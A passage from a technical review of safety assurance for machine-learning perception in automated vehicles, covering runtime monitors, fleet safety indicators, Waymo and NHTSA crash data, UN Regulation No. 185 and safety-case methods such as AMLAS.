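The input monitor removed every error in the noisy images by rejecting nearly all of them. With severe noise this was right, because the detector was wrong on 82 percent of the images. With mild noise the detector was still right on 68 percent, and the monitor rejected those too. It also rejected 95 percent of the images with severe fog, although the detector was right on most of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. Whether it is acceptable depends on the airport and on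 whether the aircraft has another way to land.

Frosted blur had the opposite result. At medium severity, the detector's error rate nearly doubled, to 39 percent, but the input monitor rejected about as many images as it did without the blur. The blur evidently did not change the four properties the monitor measures (brightness, saturation, entropy and edges) enough to trigger more rejections.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use. The experiment treats each image separately, but an aircraft takes many images during an approach, so a few rejected ones may not matter if the next is good.

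### Counting accidents instead of images

Scoring each image separately can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that has to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor checked the contrast of each image and whether detected objects appeared suddenly from nowhere. If it found a problem, the car stopped. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and faulty pixels, and scored the same runs in two ways:

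| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when tested on individual images, and it rejected few correct outputs. In simulated driving, it prevented four of eight collisions but cut driving time by 80 percent, because a false alarm on a single image stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car could start again, so the 80 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. The number of prevented collisions is too optimistic because the simulated car could stop instantly.

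In another experiment, a drone that had lost track of its position had to choose a place to land. Its monitor examined each candidate site in more detail and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed 80 percent of the hazard when the researchers scored the candidates one at a time, but only a third when they scored the place where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no safe alternative, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The safety gain for an individual image could even be negative.

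Like the closed-loop tests of detectors, these results are a reason to test a monitor together with the vehicle's response and to count accidents.

### A monitor made of fuzzy rules

An alarm is more useful if engineers can see what caused it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from *fuzzy rules*, which apply to a situation to a greater or lesser degree. Each rule has a typical example, such as a clear night on a city street with a particular brightness and contrast, and predicts whether the detector will be reliable in similar conditions. The degree to which a new image belongs to the rule falls with its distance from the example:

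```
membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²)
```

The constant σ describes how widely the rule's training examples are spread. An image at distance σ has a membership of 0.5.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 driving images from BDD100K, using the results of a large YOLOv5 detector. It learned ten rules, two of which predicted unreliable detection. One covered dark city streets on clear nights, and the other city streets under overcast skies by day. The researchers translated both into exclusions from the operational design domain, in the format of ISO 34503. An engineer can read such a rule, question it and collect more data for it, which is hardly possible with a list of neuron activations.

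As a runtime monitor, however, it caught few of the detector's errors. The detector missed something in about 41 percent of the validation images, and the monitor caught 4 percent of those errors. Its safety gain was 0.0175, its residual hazard was 0.397, and its availability cost was only 0.014. A decision tree trained on the same data had a safety gain of 0.193 and an availability cost of 0.206. The fuzzy monitor's alarms were right slightly more often than the tree's (55 percent against 48), so its main weakness was that it rarely raised one.

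A second comparison counted only hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero, while a neural network monitor had a gain of 0.0048 and a residual hazard of 0.0009, but an availability cost of 0.77. The paper's abstract states that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability, but the results support only the part about availability. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to a well-chosen operating domain, which leaves little room for improvement. This is plausible for the hazardous errors, which were rare, but not for the 41 percent of images with some kind of miss.

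Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the total is 0.00495 for the fuzzy monitor and 0.00567 for the neural network. Both totals are consistent with 13 hazardous misses, out of 2,626 images (the entire validation set) for the fuzzy monitor and about 2,290 (roughly the number inside the operating domain) for the neural network. With so few misses, and apparently different test sets, the ranking of the monitors is not reliable.

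Most monitors have a threshold that trades safety gain against availability cost. If each monitor is tested at only one threshold, differences in the results may reflect the thresholds more than the methods. It would be fairer to adjust all the monitors to the same availability cost and then compare their safety gains.

### Linking uncertainty to a hazard analysis

The monitors described so far flag low confidence or an unusual image as a problem in itself. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the harm a system could cause and works back to the conditions worth measuring. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

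The analysis starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden by an object. Engineers list the events that lead to it and follow from it, and attach operating conditions to each. For instance, rain, fog, lighting and sun angle affect detection, while a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking. The engineers connect the events in a fault tree, then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. The network also includes the quality of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the detector's uncertainty, which is estimated by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current weather, lighting and speed, and the network calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

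In a simplified example, suppose the detector fails if the camera's view is too poor or if the network itself makes a mistake, and the network makes mistakes 5 percent of the time. In clear weather, the view is too poor 1 percent of the time, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6 percent. When the car detects fog, the probability of a poor view rises to 20 percent, and the probability of failure rises to 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent. Confidence in the detector therefore falls from 0.94 to 0.76 even if its output stays the same, and the car could slow down in response.

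The multiplication assumes the two causes are independent. If the network makes its own mistakes mostly when the view is poor, the true probability of failure in fog is closer to 20 percent. Assuming independence would then overestimate the risk, unlike in cases where a detector and its backup must both fail.

Most of the initial probabilities come from expert judgement, so a confidence of 0.76 is not yet a measured success rate, although engineers can refine the probabilities with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator, where the score changed with the weather, but they did not measure whether acting on it prevented collisions. Their examples show that people need to check automatically learned limits. One set of rules, derived from simulated drives, excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h under certain lighting and fog conditions,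 but permits speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same conditions if there is little rain. In those conditions with no rain, the rules therefore both exclude and permit a speed of 60 km/h.

Monitors based on the hazard analysis have not yet been shown to improve safety, but they could address a weakness of other monitors. A detector can be equally uncertain about a distant parked car and a person behind the bumper, and a monitor based on the hazard analysis can treat the two cases differently.

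### When the monitor fails with the component

The benefit of a monitor depends on whether it works when the component does not:

```
P(undetected error) = P(error) · P(no alarm | error)
```

The second factor is the probability of silence *given* an error. Testers have to measure it on the component's actual errors, and separately for different conditions, because whatever causes the component to fail may also affect the monitor. (A safety case must also avoid counting the same prevented errors twice, once for an operating limit and once for the monitor that enforces it.)

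In the runway experiment, for example, the model monitor missed 80 percent of the detector's errors on clean images. With severe noise, the detector's error rate was four times as high, and the monitor missed 94 percent of the errors. A developer who had measured the monitor only on clean images would have predicted a residual hazard of 0.65 in severe noise, but the actual value was 0.77. The alarms also became misleading, because the detector was wrong on 89 percent of the images the monitor accepted and only 36 percent of those it rejected.

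A likely explanation is that the detector found no runway in most of the noisy images. The monitor had learned the typical scores of correct boxes, and without a box it had no scores to compare. Dario and colleagues argue more generally that a monitor tied to the inner workings of a network is sensitive to whatever disturbs that network, so they recommend placing an input monitor before it. The input monitor rejected all the severely noisy images because it measures the image directly and does not depend on the detector.

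A second network used as a monitor is not necessarily independent of the first. If both were trained on the same images, both may have had too few examples of wheelchair users. Ferreira and colleagues note that different training settings and architectures can make networks differ more in what they learn. Another sensor provides a stronger check. Researchers have used lidar to check the geometry of a camera network's output, and a second camera to find objects that the first one missed. These checks work for shape and position but help little with meaning, such as whether a sign reads 30 or 80. Heavy fog and some other conditions can also impair several kinds of sensor at once.

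The US road safety regulator is investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla introduced a system to detect degraded visibility when it changed from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Such a monitor presumably has to estimate visibility from the same images that the driving network uses, so glare or dust on a lens could impair both.

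NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), on 18 March 2026. By then it had linked nine incidents to the possible visibility problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more, FOX 13 Seattle reports. In the nine crashes, the system failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about FSD's "potential failure" to detect reduced visibility and to alert the driver in time to respond. Timing matters as much as detection, because an image-by-image test would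 count a correct warning as a success even if it arrived half a second before a collision.

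## Indicators and crash records from systems in service

A runtime monitor checks one image or one drive at a time, so developers count events across all their vehicles to find out whether a fleet is becoming more dangerous over weeks and months. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. *Leading* indicators count events that developers expect to come before harm, such as hard braking, an unplanned exit from the operational design domain, or the detector losing a pedestrian for half a second while the tracker kept the position.

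Crashes are clearly relevant to safety, but a good system has few of them. Leading indicators occur often enough to reveal a change within days, though evaluators have to show that they are related to harm.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, ties each indicator to the safety case. A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes four kinds:

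- *Vehicle-level indicators* include collisions and injuries. They also include near misses and traffic violations, which cause no loss by themselves but make one likely if there are many.
- *Fault and error rates* show whether the assumptions in the safety analysis were right. A perception system's false negatives belong here, because it may miss more objects on the road than it did in testing.
- *Surprises* are signs that the system has met something its designers did not foresee, such as an object whose label keeps changing.
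- *Recovery indicators* record how often fallback mechanisms step in and how often they work. If a safety case assumes 99 percent success and the real figure is 90, failures are ten times as common as assumed.

Fault rates matter most where redundancy hides the faults. Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can drive it, and the safety case assumes that each crashes once a year and restarts within a minute. If the crashes are independent, both computers will be down together about once in 260,000 years. If one of them actually crashes every ten minutes, passengers notice nothing because the other takes over each time, but the expected interval between double failures falls to five years. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars running around the clock, a double failure would occur about every two days.

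### From a claim to an action

An invented robotaxi operator might set up an indicator for its camera detector like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a pedestrian within 30 metres, the detector loses that person for five or more frames in a row in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Measurement | Encounters in which lidar and radar track a person for whom the detector has no box in five successive frames |
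| Exposure | 200,000 encounters, about one week of service |
| Threshold | 32 such losses |
| Action | Restrict service where the losses cluster, find the cause and reopen the claim |

At the claimed rate, the fleet should average 20 long losses a week. The count would reach 32 by chance in less than 1 percent of weeks, so engineers would seldom investigate a random fluctuation. If the true rate doubles, the count reaches 32 in about nine weeks out of ten.

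Suppose the count one week is 45, and 30 of the losses happened after dark in a single district. The tracker bridged every gap and nobody was harmed. The operator stops night service in that district, and the engineers return to the crash budget they derived the claim from. The measured rate is 2.25 times the claimed one. If this error pattern was allotted 40 percent of the budget, it now uses 90 percent. With the other shares unchanged, the total is 150 percent of what the safety case allows.

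This measurement counts a camera miss only when another sensor has detected the person, so it omits anyone all three sensors miss. A fleet total can also hide poor results in one district, just as pooled recall hid a detector's weakness in fog.

### Updating the risk estimate

An indicator above its threshold casts doubt on a safety claim but does not show how much the risk has grown. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a way to calculate the increase. The paper deals with *practical drift*, in which operators loosen a safeguard to get more done, no accident follows, and the looser practice becomes normal.

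One example is an aircraft that follows the runway centreline, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The harm to avoid is rolling off the side of the runway. The safety case describes the chain of events that could lead to this harm and the safeguards against it. For instance, if the runway markings are hard to see, a failover mechanism should disconnect the network, and if the aircraft strays anyway, emergency braking should stop it. A risk model calculates the probability of leaving the runway from the probabilities attached to each cause and safeguard.

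Each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, such as at most two failed disconnections in ten taxi operations. Data from service also update the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

```
updated success rate = (s + y) / (t + n)

risk ratio = updated probability of harm / approved probability of harm
```

Here s is the number of successes in t tests before deployment, and y is the number of successes in n uses in service.

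In the example, the failover worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 percent. Operators then leave the network connected for longer to speed up traffic, and the failover misses its original requirement in four of the next ten operations. Its updated success rate is 30/42, or 71 percent. The estimated chance of obscured markings also rises, from 5.0 to 6.7 percent. The probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, a risk ratio of 1.49, but stays in the coarse category "low". If operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the approved figure. By then the system violates its safety target, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

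The argument in the safety case follows the same chain. Its claim is that the risk is acceptable because the causes are as rare, and the safeguards as reliable, as the risk model assumes. Denney and Pai want to give each of these numbers an indicator and link each indicator to the argument, so that engineers can trace a bad measurement to the claim they need to revise. Their software, AdvoCATE, lists the indicators in red or green beside the linked claims and safeguards. They leave for future work which changes to the system and the argument should follow a bad measurement.

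The numbers are illustrative, but they show how easily such an update can go wrong. The calculation counts ten uses of the failover, six of them successful, but only four occasions on which the markings were hard to see. If the aircraft needed the failover only on those four occasions, the failover failed every time it was needed. Its updated success rate would then be 24/36, or 67 percent, and the risk ratio would be about 1.7. The threshold of two failures is also too tight for ten operations, because a failover that still worked 75 percent of the time would exceed it in 47 percent of such samples.

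### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo has published the largest crash record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. In September it first expressed the difference as a number of crashes avoided, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

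| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals follow from the counts by the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known.)

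The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, whereas human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The intervals are narrow except for serious crashes, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, 90 percent below the human rate of 6.71. In Los Angeles it is 0.86, 65 percent below the human rate of 2.49. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, so the reductions differ mostly because the human rates do.

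Police records omit many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made no such correction in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the written account of each automated crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that met this standard, including doubtful cases. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and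 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 3 percent higher.

For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimated the human injury crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the human rate. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Much of the rest presumably comes from geography, because Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, at 0.31 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was still 76 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under both methods, but the size of the human rate is far from settled.

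The injury figures are also harder to interpret because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study had nobody inside, which lowers the chance of an injury without making the driving safer. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody separately records the miles driven by careful drivers. One study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles used a stricter benchmark, newer cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

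Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeways from which California barred the company in November. Even if it included them, a car that drove into closed lanes without hitting anything would not affect the crash rate.

### The federal crash reports

Most US crash comparisons use reports that companies file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance. It does not require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

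*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a study for NHTSA, classifies 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31 percent were rear-end crashes, 21 percent were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and 20 percent were in a mixed group in which another vehicle had usually backed into the automated one. In 97 percent of the rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind. *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (Espeland, 2026) uses the same data, presents the results as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

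The reports now run to August 2026. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes and compared the driverless ones from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Because the comparison uses no mileage, it shows how the mix of crashes differs but not which group crashes more often. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough for a police report. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the automated vehicle hit the one ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. This ratio was 0.121 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), while the ratio for human drivers is 1.

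Jang also found several ways the data can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which only the other party did, although the automated vehicle was usually the one standing still. Operators send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a poor sign of severity. Companies also fill in the driver field differently. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise, which has since shut down, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

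The operators themselves write the accounts of the crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read only the written accounts reached the same conclusion in seven of them. Since June 2025, the reporting order has also had damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so a fall in filings after that date would not show that the cars had improved.

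### Why crash records seldom isolate a component

Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five. By their count, the driving system as a whole was the main contributor to at most ten crashes in about 50 million miles. An investigator would need the vehicle's internal logs to attribute these crashes to the detector, the tracker, the planner or the staff who advise the car remotely, and the public reports do not include those logs.

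Counting crashes separately for each software version leaves even fewer to analyze. Waymo pools results from all its versions because splitting the mileage would weaken the statistics. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version that drove 10 million miles would have about seven, though chance could produce anything from two to twelve. A detector could become noticeably worse without moving the count outside that range, especially if the tracker, a second sensor or an alert driver in another car made up for its errors.

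A single well-documented event can be more informative about a component than statistics are. For example, analysts could not have used an injury rate to determine that the San Antonio flood incident resulted from the car's decision to drive on rather than from its water detection.

### Disengagement counts

A *disengagement* occurs when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. California's annual reports made miles per disengagement a popular score for comparing companies, but the count mixes very different events. A driver may take over because the car is about to hit a cyclist, a sensor has dropped out, or a lorry has come uncomfortably close.

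Suppose company A tells its test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. In 100,000 miles they do so 200 times, and in two of those cases the car would otherwise have crashed. Company B tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over. They take over 20 times in the same distance, and in five of those cases the car would otherwise have crashed. B has a tenth as many disengagements as A but more than twice as many dangerous failures. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads.

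Developers can still learn from disengagements if they examine each one. The article series on UL 4600's indicators treats disengagements as raw data for the surprise count. For that count, engineers should exclude ordinary design defects, which only need fixing, and include cases in which the car met something missing from its requirements or from the description of its operating domain.

A takeover does not always prevent the crash. Wiacek's data include 21 rear-end crashes in which a safety driver had deliberately switched off the automation beforehand. The car hit the vehicle ahead in six of these, compared with six of the 418 rear-end crashes in which the automation was still on. Drivers presumably take over when a crash is already likely, so the comparison does not show that they drive worse than the system. By the first half of 2025, 89 percent of the light-vehicle crashes involved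 cars with no safety driver to take over.

### Do leading indicators predict crashes?

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Metrics and Methods for Assessing Safety Performance* (2021) recommends driving metrics for fleets of robotaxis and delivery vehicles. It divides the metrics into safety outcomes and "predictive" metrics. Both kinds describe how a vehicle drives and do not depend on its internal design, so developers can apply them to any vehicle but cannot use them to identify which component caused a close call.

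Little published evidence shows whether such metrics predict the crashes of automated vehicles. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test on data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people driving their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.883, and time to collision reached 0.832. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, while 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the metric than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 percent of the time.

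These scores show that the metric distinguishes events well, which is partly to be expected because vehicles are close together just before they collide. The metric would be nearly useless for warning of a particular crash. With an AUC of 0.88, a threshold that catches 80 percent of crashes typically also flags about 20 percent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, about one alarm in 25,000 comes before a crash.

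Developers also want to know whether a fleet or software version with more short gaps goes on to have more crashes. The SHRP2 figures do not show this, and they come from human drivers. An automated car might keep short gaps safely because it reacts faster, or keep long gaps but brake so abruptly that other drivers run into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40 percent less often, but the 95 percent interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. A metric that tracks one of these risks may not track the other. Testing the link between short gaps and crashes on automated fleets would take many software versions with enough crashes to compare, and even Waymo has only a few injury crashes per 10 million miles.

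However, an indicator can be useful in a safety case without predicting crashes. If developers claim that a detector loses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the fleet's logs show twice that rate, the claim is false and the safety case needs a new argument, even if there have been no crashes.

### In-service monitoring under UN Regulation No. 185

The UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 make this kind of monitoring mandatory. Manufacturers must keep monitoring performance and reporting on it after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and it takes effect unless enough member countries object within six months of the notice that followed (United Nations, 2026).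 A parallel technical regulation has a similar framework for monitoring and reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Manufacturers have to decide which events, or "occurrences", they must report, but the definitions are not yet settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom submitted a list of defects in the text in October, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", undefined units, and reporting templates that classify damage in conflicting ways.

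Amendments proposed by the European Commission on 2 October would add leading safety performance indicators to the reports and define the classes of occurrence by objective, measurable criteria. They would also set thresholds for the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision, for every vehicle category the regulation covers. Manufacturers would have to show how their findings lead to corrective action and to a review of the approval.

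Severity classes based on measurements would remove some of the guesswork that Teoh and colleagues faced with phrases such as "sustained minor damage". In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A threshold on the change in speed would separate these collisions from more serious ones in the same way for every manufacturer. It would not suit crashes with pedestrians, since a car that hits a person may hardly slow down.

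The proposals are candidates for a second phase of work planned for 2026 to 2028, so leading indicators are not yet compulsory. The two measures that the Commission tested, distance and time to collision, describe the whole vehicle, so if regulators require only measures like these, a manufacturer could meet the reporting duty without disclosing how often its detector loses a pedestrian.

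## Combining the measures in a safety case

Developers can use a service indicator to test a claim only if the claim is written down. They record their claims in a *safety case*, a structured argument that combines the measures. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require a safety case.

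### The parts of an argument

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. In their terms, a *claim* is an assertion about a property of the system or one of its parts. *Evidence* is factual material, such as a test record, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is a claim that the developer asserts without justifying it.

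Suppose a developer claims that a detector finds at least 95 percent of pedestrians in rain. The evidence is a test in which it found 970 out of 1,000. The developer also has to argue that those 1,000 people resemble the ones the car will meet. That argument may depend on an assumption, for instance that people in the next city carry umbrellas about as often as those in the test.

The top claim, that the system is adequately safe, is too vague to test, so developers divide it into sub-claims until test results can directly support or refute each one. Every division needs a *side claim*, which explains why the sub-claims together are enough to support the claim above them. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but a real safety case has to state and justify them. For example, when a developer multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, the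 side claim is that the safeguards fail independently.

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a second test in which the detector found only 900 of 1,000 people. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that some test images were also in the training set, removes support for the claim without showing that it is false.

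### AMLAS in six stages

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety argument for a learned component. The method runs alongside development, and each of its six stages produces one part of the argument. Their example is a network that finds stop signs. Hawkins (2025) worked through the same example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, to show how a developer could apply the AI safety standard for road vehicles.

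1. *Scoping.* Engineers start from the vehicle's safety requirements and determine what the component has to do, whatever technology it uses. It must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. *Requirements.* The team translates these into measures that suit a network. The performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is that this score holds across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are partly hidden or damaged.
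3. *Data.* The images must be relevant to the vehicle and its roads, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. The team divides them into development data, internal test data and verification data.
4. *Training.* Developers train many candidate networks, log the reasons for their choices, and select the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and phantom ones.
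5. *Verification.* People who did not develop the network test it on images it has never processed. They deliberately include hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers check that the component still meets its requirements in the vehicle. Converting a network for a small onboard computer can reduce the precision of its weights, so the testers repeat the verification on that computer. The team also logs its assumptions about the inputs and sets up monitoring to detect when they no longer hold.

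If the result at any stage is bad, the team may have to return to an earlier one. Researchers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. These studies show that teams can use the method, but they do not measure whether it reduces accidents.

### Weak links in the stop sign example

Information is lost between the first stage and the second. Suppose a network finds 92 percent of stop signs and never reports a phantom. Its average precision is about 0.92, so it meets the performance requirement of 0.90, but it fails the 95 percent requirement from which the engineers derived that 0.90. Average precision also summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one. Hawkins notes that developers must show that an average precision of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. Paterson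 and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions.

Both accounts of the 95 percent requirement begin with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but neither gives that number or shows how it leads to 95 percent of frames. A network that missed one sign in 20 in every frame and detected the others in every frame would meet the requirement, just as the taxiing sign detector could meet its recall target while missing some signs entirely.

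The wording of a requirement can undermine a safety case. In Hawkins's version, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits the component to detect nonexistent signs in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably meant a limit of 1 percent, which is what Paterson and colleagues give.

The data requirement is also hard to meet. The dataset must include images of every viable combination of the listed conditions, of which there are up to 1,728. It has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class, which is fewer than the number of possible combinations. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The safety argument must then include evidence that the network responds to synthetic rain as it would to real rain.

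Hawkins tests robustness by adding artificial haze until the score falls below 0.90, which happens at a haze level of 0.5. If the fog on the roads is thicker than that, one option is to renegotiate the requirement to limit how much fog the system operates in. Someone would first have to find out how many metres of visibility correspond to a haze level of 0.5.

### A compact argument for a pedestrian detector

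The same structure can hold the measures for a hypothetical robotaxi with a camera-based pedestrian detector. A *silent miss* occurs when the detector fails to find a person and no alarm sounds. Engineers have used the car's crash budget to derive a limit of 2 silent misses per 10,000 encounters. Lidar and the planner must handle any that occur. If an alarm counts as a detection, this limit requires a per-person recall of at least 0.9998.

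| Measure | Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | 2 silent misses in 10,000 encounters keep the car within its crash budget | Hazard analysis and crash simulations | Lidar may miss the same people |
| Operating limit | The car avoids at least four fifths of encounters in fog | Its fog alarms compared with visibility meters | Fog may arrive during a trip |
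| Runtime monitor | Outside fog, an alarm accompanies at least a fifth of the detector's misses, in time for the car to slow down | Recorded misses in clear weather and rain | False alarms may cause dangerous braking |
| Residual risk bound | The complete system stays within the limit, with 95 percent confidence | 100,000 test encounters | The test may include too few wheelchair users |
| Service indicator | The rate stays within the limit after release | Weekly counts from the fleet | The count omits people whom every sensor misses |

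The detector has the error rates used earlier to compare operating limits. Per million encounters, the expected results are:

| Situation | Encounters | Detector's misses | Avoided by the fog limit | Flagged by the monitor | Silent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900,000 | 90 | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| Rain | 90,000 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 235 | 80 | 27 | 128 |

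The detector alone would exceed the limit of 200 per million. With both safeguards, the car has 128 silent misses in the 992,000 encounters that remain, or 129 per million.

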